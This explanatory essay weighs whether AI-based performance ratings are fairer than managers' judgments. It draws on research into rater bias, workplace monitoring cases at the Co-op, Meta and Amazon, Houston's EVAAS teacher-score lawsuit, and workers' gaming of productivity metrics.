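The figures for quantity come from only three to five samples, so they are weak evidence. Still, replacing a supervisor's opinion with a count would nearly close the gap between Black and White employees' scores in some of these data and widen it in others, so an employer can't assume that the change will bring the scores closer together.

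*A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1985) reports a more direct sign of rater bias. On average, White raters gave higher ratings to White employees, and Black raters gave higher ratings to Black employees. If both groups were judging only the work, the gap should not change direction with the rater's race. However, the White and Black raters were not always judging the same people. The meta-analysis also included 74 studies with White raters but only 14 with Black raters, and some of the studies took place in laboratories.

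The average gap between women's and men's performance ratings is tiny. Joshi, Son and Roh's *When can women close the gap?* combines 93 samples, totaling nearly 96,000 people, and finds a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Gender Proportionality Effects on Job Performance* covers 158 studies and puts women slightly ahead, by 0.10, with similar results for supervisors' ratings and for objective measures such as sales. These averages give little support to the idea that most managers mark women down in ordinary performance ratings, though some surely do.

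### Equal ratings, unequal rewards

Larger differences appear after the rating. Joshi and colleagues found a gap between men and women of 0.56 standard deviations in rewards, which include salary, bonuses and promotions, 14 times the gap in ratings. The gap in rewards doesn't measure bias either, since men and women often work in different jobs and industries.

Castilla largely avoided this problem by using ServiCo's personnel records, which contain 38,832 evaluations of 8,818 employees from 1996 to 2003. The analysis compares people with the same rating, job, work unit and supervisor, and with similar education and length of service. Supervisors gave women and minority staff much the same ratings as White men in the same jobs and units. Someone more senior then recommended the raises. For the same rating, salaries grew by about 0.4 per cent less a year for women than for men, and by about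 0.4 to 0.6 per cent less for Black and Hispanic employees than for White employees.

An "outstanding" rating added about 2.4 per cent more to an employee's salary than a rating for consistently meeting expectations. The penalty for being a woman was about a sixth as large. It is small in any one year but can recur every year. Castilla attributes the penalty to the discretion and weak accountability of the people who set raises, and reports that neither employees nor administrators seemed to be aware of it.

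This supports only part of the case for AI ratings. ServiCo's senior staff rewarded equal performers unequally, as supporters of AI would expect. But the problem was in the raises, so it would have remained even if software had written the ratings instead of supervisors. Software would have helped only if it had also set the raises or alerted the company to the pattern. A yearly table of raises by rating, sex and race could also have alerted the company.

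Stressing how fair a system is may even increase bias. In three experiments by Castilla and Benard (2010), people with managerial experience recommended bonuses, promotions and dismissals for several employee profiles. The experiments had 445 participants in total, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How meritocratic is meritocracy?* (2015). Participants showed more bias in favour of men over equally performing women when the company's culture promoted meritocracy. Managers who believe the system is fair may check their own decisions less carefully. The experiments did not involve AI, but telling managers that an AI rating is "very objective" could plausibly have the same effect on how they use it.

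### Ratings of potential

Managers' ratings are more open to bias when they must guess. Benson, Li and Shue (2022), in *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied 29,809 management-track employees of a North American retail chain between 2011 and 2015. Every year managers rated each employee from 1 to 3 on both past performance and potential, a forecast of future contribution. Women were 7.4 per cent more likely than men to receive the top rating for performance but 28 per cent less likely to receive it for potential. The annual promotion rate was 11.0 per cent for women and 12.6 per cent for men, and potential ratings accounted for about half of that difference.

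Managers' lower forecasts for women could have been right, so Benson and colleagues checked what happened next. Among men and women with the same performance and potential ratings, the women had higher performance ratings a year later and were less likely to leave. Even so, managers again gave them lower potential ratings. This is much better evidence of bias than a gap in ratings alone, because it shows that managers' forecasts for women were too low and that managers did not correct them.

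The later performance ratings are also managers' opinions and may be too generous to women. The *Supplemental Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025) therefore looks at 1,062 employees who also had sales records. The women did better than the men against their sales goals and had higher performance ratings, but they received lower potential ratings.

Office politics seems to be part of the explanation. Men were more likely to quit after missing a promotion, and managers appear to have given higher potential ratings to people they were afraid of losing. This fear accounts for an estimated 12 to 14 per cent of the gap in potential ratings, according to the appendix. Software has an advantage here because it has no team to hold together, and so no incentive of its own to favour people who might leave.

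Benson and colleagues estimate that ignoring potential ratings in promotion decisions would nearly eliminate the gap between women and men, but that those promoted would perform worse on average. The ratings are biased but still help predict who will do well. A system that counts only past output could therefore be fairer to women at this retailer but worse at finding good store managers. Raising the potential ratings of the best-performing women would do better on both counts, according to the same estimates, although managers might respond by rating women's potential even lower.

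The pattern isn't universal. Kordsmeyer, Godehardt and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions*, examined the 2021 ratings of 20,199 employees at a wholesale company that operates in more than 30 countries. Men's ratings were higher by 0.05 standard deviations for performance and 0.22 for potential, but neither difference was statistically significant once the analysis accounted for which of the company's 43 subsidiaries people worked in. Men and women with the same ratings also had similar chances of promotion. These managers don't represent managers everywhere, so an employer that wants to know whether its own are biased has to examine its own records.

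### What workers consider fair

Employers also care whether staff accept a rating, because people who feel cheated may leave. *UNH research finds employees perceive computers as more trustworthy* (University of New Hampshire, 2025) describes an experiment by Yunshil Cha, who teaches accounting at the university. Cha asked 120 people to imagine they were employees whom either a supervisor or an AI system would evaluate. Some learned that the supervisor had earlier recommended them for promotion over their teammates, while others learned that the supervisor had recommended the teammates instead. All the participants then rated how trustworthy the evaluation was on a seven-point scale.

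| Whom the supervisor had recommended | Trust in AI | Trust in the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| The teammates | 4.66 | 2.71 |
| The participant | 4.43 | 5.08 |

Trust in the AI system hardly differed between the two situations, while trust in the supervisor differed by more than two points. The experiment therefore shows distrust of a hostile supervisor more than enthusiasm for AI. Participants who expected the supervisor to favour them trusted the supervisor slightly more than the AI, even though favouritism is also a bias. Some of them may have partly taken "trustworthy" to mean "likely to be good for me".

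Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) found in *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* that people judge algorithmic personnel decisions less fair than human ones because they think algorithms leave out context. For example, a salesperson whose largest client goes bankrupt will have poor sales figures that quarter. A reasonable manager would know why, but the salesperson may doubt that the software's rating accounts for the bankruptcy.

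Both findings can hold because people want a rater who knows the whole story and has no grudge against them. An employee with a decent manager gains little from an automated rating and loses the chance to explain. An employee with a hostile manager expects the manager to ignore the bankrupt client or bring up something worse, so losing the manager's knowledge of the context matters much less.

Cha's imaginary system was also unusually thorough. Its evaluations took into account teamwork, leadership and potential for growth, just as the supervisor's did, along with hours and completed tasks. Participants might have had less trust in a program that counted keystrokes. They also couldn't know which evaluation was more accurate, so an employer can use their answers to help predict how staff will react to a system, but not to judge whether the system is right.

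### Whether software would do better

No amount of evidence that managers are biased can show that a particular AI system is less biased.

Sometimes the program picks up the managers' bias. In Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025), Lauren Hicks, a lawyer who represents employers, says that if a company's old reviews contain harsher scores for employees of a particular race, an AI system can absorb the pattern and may repeat it more consistently than a person would. If the retailer in the study of potential ratings had trained a model to predict those ratings, a more accurate model would have reproduced the lower ratings for women more closely. Deleting the column for sex might not have prevented this, because job history and other records can reveal much the same information.

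A system that scores the work directly, without learning from old reviews, does not inherit their faults. It can still have others. Rilke and Sliwka found that even leniency and centrality reappear when an LLM rates people one at a time without clear objective standards. Some employers are cautious for now. JPMorgan Chase lets managers use an internal chatbot to help with evaluations, but its guidelines forbid using the chatbot to assign performance scores or decide promotions, according to Bloomberg Government.

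The usual comparison also favors AI because it is against a single manager whose ratings nobody checks. An employer could instead use more raters, agree on standards before the year starts, and require the people who set raises to explain them. If these steps removed most of the noise and bias, AI's remaining advantage would be its lower cost.

An employer could test whether software rates people more fairly than managers do by having both rate the same people on the same work, then comparing each set of ratings with evidence that neither had used, such as the following year's sales. It would have to do this separately for women and men and for each racial group, since an overall improvement can hide a wider gap between groups.

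## The case that monitoring harms workers even when the scores are right

Many unions, privacy scholars and workers would oppose using software to rate staff even if it were more accurate than managers for every group of workers. They object to what the employer has to record to produce the scores, and to what else it can do with those records. For example, a worker may think an employer had no business logging an eleven-minute toilet break, even if the log is correct to the second.

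Better accuracy can increase the harm. If software guesses from a woman's habits that she is pregnant or about to join a union, a correct guess may harm her more than a wrong one.

### Privacy and dignity

Co-op Legal Services, part of the British grocery and funerals group, advises people on wills, probate and estates. *The Guardian* reported on 8 October 2026 that the firm was using an AI system from OpenAI to record and score its staff's calls with clients. Rose (2026), in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*, reports that the system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call. Managers use the pass and fail marks to analyse performance. The system had been introduced within the previous two months and covered dozens of staff, according to bdnews24.com's *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026).

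A whistleblower called the system "oppressive and dystopian". An anonymous staff member said it created distrust and, unlike occasional compliance checks, monitored "absolutely every word that you say". Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) reports that staff can spend several hours a day under this monitoring and that some callers are recently bereaved.

In a hypothetical but plausible case, an adviser takes ten calls a day for 20 days a month. A supervisor who listens to five of those calls and marks each on 50 criteria makes 250 judgements. Software that marks every call on the same criteria makes 10,000, which is 40 times as many.

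The critics' best argument about privacy is that workers need some time when nobody is judging them. The adviser's loss isn't obvious, since the calls were always work and a supervisor could always have listened. But when the employer checked only a sample of calls, an adviser could get flustered with a grieving client, recover and finish the call well, and usually nobody marked the bad minute. Checking every call also raises a related but separate concern about dignity, because the employer no longer needs to trust its staff as it did when most calls went unchecked.

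*Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions* (Rosenblum, 2026) compares Amazon's warehouses to the panopticon, an 18th-century design for a circular prison in which one guard could watch every cell. The prisoners could not tell when the guard was looking, so they had to behave as if he always was. Software that scores every call removes that uncertainty. Seema Patel, a lecturer at Stanford Law School, argues in The Guardian's *You feel like you're in prison* (2024) that AI lets employers record, control and discipline hundreds of thousands of workers in a way that no group of human managers could.

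A program is arguably less intrusive than a supervisor if it gives its feedback only to the adviser and then deletes the transcript, because no supervisor is there to remember an embarrassing call or gossip about it. This argument is weaker when managers receive the marks.

It is also unclear how many of the Co-op's staff feel as the whistleblower does. Rose reports that the firm has had no formal complaints or grievances about the system, and that staff did not mention it negatively in a recent survey. This is some evidence that the anger isn't widespread, although the system was new and staff have to give their names to complain formally. Teachers at Multiverse, a British training company, have made similar complaints, calling the AI monitoring of their online classes "remorseless" and "unnerving", according to bdnews24.com. Researchers would need to measure whether monitoring raises stress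 on average, but the dignity argument doesn't depend on the answer, because people can be right to resent treatment even when they cope well with it.

### Consent that a worker can't refuse

In April 2026 Meta told its American employees that it would install software called the Model Capability Initiative on their computers. The software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took occasional screenshots. Meta wanted the data to train AI agents, which were still bad at things like using drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts. A spokesperson said the company would use the data only for training, not for performance assessments, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026).

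If Meta kept that promise, there was no score, and the objections that followed were to the recording itself. When an employee asked how to opt out, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, answered, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop". Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports this exchange and adds that employees could avoid the program only by moving to Europe, where privacy and employment law prevented Meta from running it.

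Consent normally justifies an intrusion because the person could have refused. An employee who refuses monitoring may lose their job, or may reasonably fear that they will, so their agreement is weak evidence that they accept it. Meta was about to lay off a tenth of its workforce when it announced its monitoring program, so employees had particular reason to fear being seen as difficult.

Employers can argue that workers can't refuse most conditions of a job. A surgeon has to scrub, and anyone who dislikes the software can resign. Critics reply that surgery isn't safe without scrubbing, whereas a Meta accountant can do the accounts without training an AI model. They add that resigning helps only if other employers behave differently, and most workers at large American organisations told Equitable Growth that they were monitored in some way.

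Consent also requires people to know what they are agreeing to. GMB (2025), a British general union, surveyed members about AI at work and found that many were unsure how the AI reached decisions or where their data went. The union adds, in its paper for a City of London consultative committee, that it had recently asked for risk assessments of AI processes and received none.

A signature on an employment contract can't justify monitoring. Monitoring may still be justified, but the employer needs some other justification, such as a real need for the data or an agreement with a union that could have refused.

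Meta relaxed the program in June by letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request full exemptions, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. DIGIT reports that employees who handled sensitive material and remote workers with bandwidth problems were among those who could request an exemption. These changes addressed particular intrusions, but employees still needed the company's permission to stay out of the program.

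### Inferences about health and private life

Meta's program could observe employees in Gmail. When staff asked how the company would avoid collecting information about their health or finances, Bosworth suggested that people with concerns avoid checking personal email on a work computer. Employees also worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta said it had safeguards for sensitive content.

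Bosworth's advice is sensible, but it protects only what people can keep off the computer. Much of what a work record reveals comes from its pattern. Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner shows several short gaps every morning for six weeks. She may be pregnant, have a bowel condition, or feel sick from a new medication. An office worker's typing may slow down months before he tells anyone about a tremor. Neither has disclosed anything, and they can hide the pattern only by changing how they work.

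An employer can uncover a worker's health condition without looking for it. A program that flags "unusual" idle time will flag a woman whose morning sickness causes it. If her manager then asks her to explain the idle time, as managers reportedly do with American mail carriers' toilet breaks, she must choose between disclosing her condition and accepting a worse rating. If she discloses it, the manager can correct the rating, but she has given up her privacy to get an accurate score.

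Making monitoring fair by adding context is difficult because an employer can only excuse an illness it knows about. Formal leave handles this fairly well, since the system that measures output needs only the dates, not the diagnosis. But there is no similar process to account for the many small variations in a working day.

### Data gathered for one purpose and used for another

*Privacy in Context* (2010), by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, argues that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that moving it to another setting can wrong them even if it was never secret. A patient who tells her doctor about her drinking has not agreed to let her landlord know. The same objection applies when employers, to save money, rate people with records they already hold for other reasons, such as warehouse scans. A picker scans a box to record its location in the stock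 system, and may not expect the scan to count as evidence of idleness.

Meta staff objected partly on these grounds. *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models* asked for a commitment that covered contract workers and interns as well as employees, and said that "collecting and repurposing" such data raised concerns about privacy, consent and trust. Some opponents of the program specifically feared that Meta would train systems on their work and then replace them. This fear was plausible, since Bosworth had told staff of a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and people direct and review them.

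Meta's promise not to use the recordings in appraisals covered only one possible reuse, and a company can change its policy while it still holds the data. Even without such a change, anyone at the company could read sensitive employee data, and Meta paused the program on 22 June 2026 after this emerged. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the exposed material included private conversations, transcriptions and performance data. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, according to *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*.

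Tech Times UK reported that more than 1,600 employees signed the petition, while Business Standard reported more than 1,800. The protest probably helped win the 30-minute pauses, but the exposed data was the immediate reason Meta halted the program. In September, Business Standard reported that Meta had suspended the program, not cancelled it, and that taking part would be optional if it returned. Meta has not explained how it used the data it had already collected.

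The Co-op describes its call scoring as quality assurance, but *The Guardian* reported that it also uses the data partly to find ways to improve sales. The two aims can conflict. An adviser might decide not to mention another service to a client who has just lost her husband, but might mention it after all if someone will study the call for missed sales. How the firm uses the data therefore matters to the client as well as the adviser.

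### The chilling of organising

Amazon has a tool called Atlas that scores each warehouse for the risk of union activity. It became public because of a legal dispute between Amazon and Unifor, a Canadian union, over a warehouse near Vancouver. Atlas isn't a performance appraisal, since it rates warehouses, not individual workers, but it uses the kinds of records that employers also collect for appraisals.

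The 2024 documents describe a model with "hundreds of data points". According to Rosenblum, these include injuries, staff turnover, completed training, local minimum wages, the building's temperature and its distance from other workplaces with union activity. Atlas also takes in workers' answers to daily questions, their posts on an internal bulletin board and discussions on Reddit, and it uses AI to pick out common phrases. Managers record organising as "employee relations events", each with a severity score. Protests, work stoppages and signing union cards all count as high severity.

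Each warehouse then gets a score from 100 to 900, where a lower score means a higher risk, and a tier from 1 to 5. Tier 1 means "future activity is imminent". Breese (2026), in *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses*, found 16 warehouses in that tier, including two in Britain, one near Coventry and one in Sutton Coldfield. In the spreadsheet, the threat at four of the 16 was rated high enough to send a "rapid response" team, which Rosenblum describes as travelling union busters.

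Amazon denies that Atlas surveils individuals. It told Breese that the tool covers "site/building level activity only" and that the company does not track individual employees' opinions or union membership. It said Atlas helps it see where staff need more support and address the issues they raise. Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026) reports that the company also denied using Atlas to counter union activity.

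The first part of this reply fits the documents, which score buildings, and it answers the fear that Atlas singles out particular workers for punishment. The denial about union activity is much harder to accept, because according to the documents the framework evaluates "labour union targets" and labour "threats". But the claim about support has some substance. The main complaints that Atlas listed at one Staten Island site were about bathroom breaks, rest breaks, equipment, managers and temperature. Workers would benefit from a cooler building even if Amazon cooled it to keep a union out.

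The unions argue that workers have to talk to each other before they can organise. If workers think the employer is reading, some will keep quiet, and their silence makes the others think they are alone. This can happen even if the employer never identifies or punishes anyone, so a building-level score doesn't prevent it. But monitoring can deter only people who know about it or suspect it. Garfield Hylton, a GMB member at the Coventry warehouse, knew that Amazon logged every scan but learned about Atlas only shortly before he spoke to Breese, so Atlas can hardly have silenced him before then.

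While it was secret, Atlas could also have harmed organising in another way, by giving managers early warning. Rachel Fagan, a GMB organiser, says that Amazon uses the technology to "outwit or manoeuvre" workers who want a union. This objection is stronger when the forecasts are accurate, because better forecasts give managers a larger advantage. Even a small advantage can matter. In July 2024, 49.5 per cent of the 2,600 Coventry workers who voted backed recognition of GMB, according to *GMB narrowly misses bid for Amazon union recognition* (Webber, 2024). The union lost by 28 votes, so it would have won if 15 people had voted the other way. Whether Atlas affected the result is unknown.

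Unions had complained about Amazon long before the Atlas documents appeared. Amnesty International wrote to the company in September 2020 about claims that it tracked organising, and wrote again in October after receiving no reply. In UNI Europa's *Over 20 Union Leaders Demand Europe Crackdown on Amazon’s Invasive Worker Surveillance* (2024), the leaders of unions with more than eight million members asked European data protection authorities to oversee Amazon more closely.

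### How employers answer

Workers have more reason to accept safety than any other justification for monitoring. A sensor that wakes a lorry driver who is nodding off may save the driver's life and other people's. Amazon's UK safety policy commits the company to using its technology to help prevent injuries at work. Monitoring that prevents injuries largely meets the dignity objection, because it protects the person it watches. Individual consent also matters less, since one driver's refusal would endanger others on the road. But safety doesn't meet the objection to reusing the data, because the alarm can wake the driver without sending a score to a leaderboard. Drivers who know that every alarm counts against them also have a reason to cover the sensor.

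Security justifies some monitoring that staff can't opt out of. A company that keeps no record of who opened which file can't tell whether a thief is using an employee's account, and a thief would opt out if they could. This justifies keeping access logs and letting a security team read them, but not counting keystrokes for an appraisal. Nor does it justify Meta's program, whose stated purpose was to train AI. The exposure of Meta's data also shows that a large store of recordings is a security risk.

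Many employers say that they monitor workers to coach them. The Co-op says that its system allows "more informed support, coaching and development" and doesn't make decisions. Burger King says much the same about Patty, its headset assistant. Good coaching can be very useful to a new adviser who would otherwise hear about mistakes only from angry clients. If managers do make the decisions, the coaching defence also answers John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union, who says that "unaccountable computer systems should not be people's managers". It answers the privacy objection only if the employer keeps coaching separate from appraisal, for example by showing the marks only to the adviser. The Co-op's managers reportedly use the marks to analyse performance, so its staff have reason to treat the monitoring as a test.

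The employers' best argument for scoring every call is that a small sample is unfair. If an adviser handles 80 per cent of her calls well and a supervisor marks five at random, there is about a one in four chance that no more than three will be good, which would make her appear to handle 60 per cent or fewer well. Scoring 200 calls instead of five reduces the typical error from chance from 18 percentage points to under 3. Clients benefit too. If she gives seriously wrong advice in two of those 200 calls, a random check of five has a 5 per cent chance of including either one, and a grieving family might miss a legal deadline because nobody caught the mistake.

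This is a strong reply to the complaint that a rating depends on luck, and it gives the Co-op a reason other than distrust to check every call. Staff still lose privacy, but they and their clients may get something in return. A random sample of 50 calls would already reduce the typical error in an adviser's rating to about 6 points, so most of the gain in fairness comes from the first quarter of the calls. Only the search for rare, serious mistakes needs all 200. A firm could therefore have the software check every call for a short list of errors that could harm a client, and apply the other criteria to a sample. The firm would still record everything, but it usually wouldn't score how an adviser spoke to a client such as the widow.

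## The case that the scores measure the wrong things

Critics who study measurement argue that an employer can calculate a score correctly and still not learn how well someone works. If an employer scores all 200 of an adviser's calls, her score no longer depends on which five a supervisor happens to hear. But if the checklist leaves out something important, none of the 200 scores will reflect it.

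*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains why a score can measure the wrong thing. Nobody can observe "teacher effectiveness" directly, as they can observe a person's height. They have to infer it from something they can observe, such as test results, and the inference rests on assumptions that may be false. For example, the software for Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, treated all the wages that reached a claimant's account within a one-month period as one month's pay. Someone who earned £1,000 a month and received it on 30 March and 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result.

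Jacobs and Wallach distinguish reliability from validity. A reliable measure gives similar results when the thing it measures has not changed. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 in one year and 96 in the next, which suggests that his score was not reliable. A valid measure measures what its users think it measures. Shoe size can be measured very reliably, but it would be useless for rating salespeople. Validity is a matter of degree, and researchers can test it by asking whether a measure covers the whole job, whether it agrees with other good measures, whether it predicts what it should, and what happens when people use it.

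### What a score can omit or wrongly include

A count of closed support tickets can leave out part of an employee's job. Suppose Priya closes 40 tickets in a month. Ben closes 30, but he also answers questions from four colleagues, each of whom closes three more tickets because of his help. Ben has added 42 tickets to the team's total and Priya 40, yet he ranks ten tickets behind her because the other twelve are credited to his colleagues.

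A measure can also reflect things the worker doesn't control. An agent who takes calls from people cancelling their contracts will probably get worse customer ratings than one who takes new orders, and a picker with a faulty scanner will look slow. Employers who know about these differences can reduce the problem by comparing people who do the same work with the same equipment.

One score can have both faults. For *It's Always a Losing Game*, Sum, Shi and Fox (2024) interviewed a woman who had taught English online under software that rated her expressions and movements. Its feedback was that she had smiled in only 17 of 30 minutes and made poor eye contact. She said she used many props and lost marks whenever she looked away to fetch one. Low marks affected her pay. By her account, none of the feedback concerned whether her pupils had learned any English, and the software penalised her for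 a teaching method that may have helped them.

### How Houston scored its teachers

The school district in Houston, Texas, tried harder than most employers to rate staff only on what they could control. It paid the software company SAS for EVAAS, a value-added model, which is a statistical method that estimates how much each teacher contributes to pupils' progress. Ranking teachers by test results alone would have favoured those whose pupils were already doing well. EVAAS dates from the 1980s and is much simpler than an LLM, but it too turned existing records into ratings that could lead to teachers losing their jobs.

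In simplified form, the model that Jacobs and Wallach describe is

pupil's test score = average score + effects of current and earlier teachers + error.

The average is for the same subject, grade and year. If two teachers share a pupil, the model weights their effects by how much of the teaching each did. It treats every teacher as average until the results provide enough evidence otherwise.

The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) explains that the software rated each teacher by dividing the teacher's estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the estimate. The result was an index with five categories.

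| Index | Pupils' growth compared with the average |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Under −2 | Well below |

In an invented example, the pupils of two teachers both fall 2.6 points short of expected growth. One teacher has 100 pupils and a standard error of 1.25, so her index is about −2.1 and her rating is "well below". The other has 20 pupils and a standard error of 2.8, so her index is about −0.9 and her rating is "no detectable difference". The smaller class does warrant more caution. But a principal who reads the category as a measure of teaching quality will conclude that one teacher is much worse, even though both groups of pupils fell short by the same amount.

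The district first used the scores to award bonuses. In spring 2011 it declined to renew 221 teachers' contracts, some of them partly because of low scores. From 2012 to 2014, pupils' progress counted for half of a teacher's appraisal.

### Scores that changed from year to year

Amrein-Beardsley and Collins (2012), in *The SAS Education Value-Added Assessment System (SAS® EVAAS®)*, examined the records of four teachers who lost their jobs in 2011. Three of them had these scores:

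| Teacher and subject | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, maths | −2.03 | +0.68 | +0.16 | +3.46 |
| B, maths | none | −1.07 | −2.36 | +1.62 |
| D, reading | +0.36 | −0.17 | −2.28 | −3.88 |

Teacher A had gone from the lowest category in maths to the highest, and her colleagues had named her Teacher of the Year in 2010. Teacher B's latest score was her best, and another maths teacher had taught nearly half of her pupils for as much time as she had. Teacher D's worst year came when the school gave her an unusually large number of pupils who were still learning English. Teacher C had negative scores in every subject every year. She taught remedial classes of sixth-graders aged 10 to 15, and almost half of her pupils had repeated at least one year.

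These cases show what the scores could miss, but not how often they missed it. The four teachers' lawyer chose the cases and hired Amrein-Beardsley as an expert witness. Supervisors' ratings of teachers A and D also fell sharply in their last year, so the district may have had other reasons to let them go. Amrein-Beardsley and Collins compare three of the teachers' results to coin flips. That pattern makes the scores a poor reason to dismiss someone, but it doesn't prove that the model was wrong, because an exactly average teacher should score above zero about half the time.

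An article by Amrein-Beardsley and Tray Geiger in the education magazine Kappan covers more than 1,700 Houston teachers between 2012 and 2015. More than 65 per cent of them moved by at least two of the five rating categories from one year to the next.

Chance alone would produce some of this. If errors follow a bell curve and the standard errors are correct, about 23 of every 1,000 exactly average teachers will score below −2 in a given year. Over three years, about 67 will do so at least once. The true figures were probably higher in Houston, because Jesse Rothstein, a Berkeley economist who also testified for the teachers, found that EVAAS scores were less precise than reported.

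The best evidence in the model's favour comes from economists who had no part in the lawsuit. Cullen, Koedel and Parsons (2016), in *The Compositional Effect of Rigorous Teacher Evaluation on Workforce Quality*, agree that scores from a single year are "quite noisy", so they combined each teacher's scores from several earlier years. When teachers changed school or grade, pupils' maths results there rose or fell by about as much as the combined scores predicted. The scores therefore contained real information about who could raise test results, but principals had only the less reliable yearly scores.

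It is harder to establish whether raising test results amounts to good teaching. The combined measure explained 13 per cent of the variation in principals' ratings of classroom practice, a correlation of about 0.36. The tests may miss much of what principals notice, or principals may notice the wrong things. Principals' ratings also depend partly on which pupils are in the class, so neither measure can serve as the standard for judging the other.

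The model also failed to remove some influences outside a teacher's control. According to NEPC's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses’ Findings about the EVAAS*, Rothstein found that in some grades and subjects, teachers whose pupils had done exceptionally well the year before were very unlikely to score highly. A pupil who already gets nearly everything right has little room to improve on the test, however good the teacher is.

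Teachers in schools with more poor pupils and more English learners also had lower scores. Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger think bias in the model is the more likely explanation, but these schools may also find it harder to attract good teachers. Cullen and colleagues found more low-scoring teachers in low-achieving schools, but they built their measure from EVAAS scores, so the finding can't show which explanation is right. In a later paper on Houston, *Methodological Concerns About the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS)*, Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger say only that EVAAS estimates were "possibly more biased" than those of other value-added models.

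### Why teachers could not check their scores

SAS treated its program as a trade secret and did not show it even to the district, which never audited the scores. Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of their pupils. They couldn't recalculate their own scores, because each score depended on the results of pupils across the district and sometimes the state. During the lawsuit, Rothstein read the code on a laptop in the office of SAS's lawyer but still couldn't reproduce the scores.

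The district admitted that mistakes could happen but would not promptly correct them. It told teachers that changing one person's information would mean paying SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could change all the other teachers' reports.

Yet in 2012 the district added low value-added scores to its official reasons for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of teachers it rated ineffective, and judged principals partly on whether the district met that goal. The district defined "ineffective" as an index of −2 or lower, so the difference between −1.99 and −2.01 could affect whether a teacher kept their job, although it was almost no evidence of a difference in teaching.

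The Houston Federation of Teachers and several of its members sued the school district in 2014. The district asked the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas to decide the case without a trial. In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith let the teachers pursue one of their claims, that the district had denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before a public body takes away a protected job. He compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests and couldn't get a retest because the samples had been destroyed. The teachers also had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. Smith did not order SAS to reveal its program. He wrote that if a public agency can't combine secret algorithms with a fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy.

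The district won on everything else, including the claim that the scores were an irrational way to find effective teachers. The legal standard is low, and Smith held that governments may use "blunt tools". The teachers' own expert had also agreed that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. The ruling is therefore weaker support for the measurement critics than it may appear, because the teachers won only on the question of correct calculation, which Smith treated as separate from valid measurement.

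The case never reached trial. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union AFT, the district agreed in October 2017 not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they couldn't independently test. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

### What people do when they know what counts

Houston's teachers knew that test results counted, even if they couldn't reproduce the formula. Rothstein and Amrein-Beardsley both warned that the scores would reward teaching to the test over equally good teaching of other things. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. Even if test results are a fair sign of learning while teachers ignore them, they may become a worse one after months of drilling.

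Sum and colleagues describe how workers respond to cruder measures. They interviewed ten people, three of whom had been managers, and analysed 200 Reddit posts from 2019 to 2022 about workplace surveillance. Some workers used "mouse jigglers", devices or programs that move the cursor so that a tracker registers activity. One person built a jiggler from a fan, a steel bar, a plastic container, duct tape and a rock, and another jammed a hairpin into a keyboard.

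Others changed how they worked. A marketing coordinator said a colleague clicked at random after finishing all her tasks. A man who rated chatbot answers could rate one in two minutes, do something else for five and then press "submit", so the software recorded seven minutes of work. A telephone interviewer called out-of-service numbers. Another worker held back because her employer would make any faster pace the new norm and cut her bonus when she couldn't keep it up.

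The jiggler makes people look busier than they are, and holding back makes them look slower than they could be. An employer who sees only the totals can't tell how much of either is going on. Nor can we tell from these accounts how common such behaviour is, because Reddit users are younger and more often male than workers in general, and the advertisement for interviewees mentioned surveillance, which probably attracted people who disliked it. But the random clicking matters even as a single case, because the colleague had already done her work and the tracker gave her a reason to waste time.

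### Rating staff by how much AI they use

In 2026 several technology companies repeated this mistake with AI by counting the tokens employees used. A token count shows how much text the AI processed, not how useful the result was. If one programmer uses 20,000 tokens to solve a problem with a clear instruction, and another uses 2 million because the agent keeps trying approaches that fail, the second has a count 100 times as high for the same result.

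Meta employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, Fortune (2026) reported, or about 700 million each. The top user on the company's unofficial leaderboard used 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average. It is hard to believe that this person was 400 times as productive. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reported that some of Microsoft's most senior engineers ranked in the top five there, although people at that level had previously written little code. AI may have let them program again, or they may have just been experimenting. Another Microsoft engineer admitted to inflating their own use to avoid being seen using too few tokens, rather than to reach the leaderboard.

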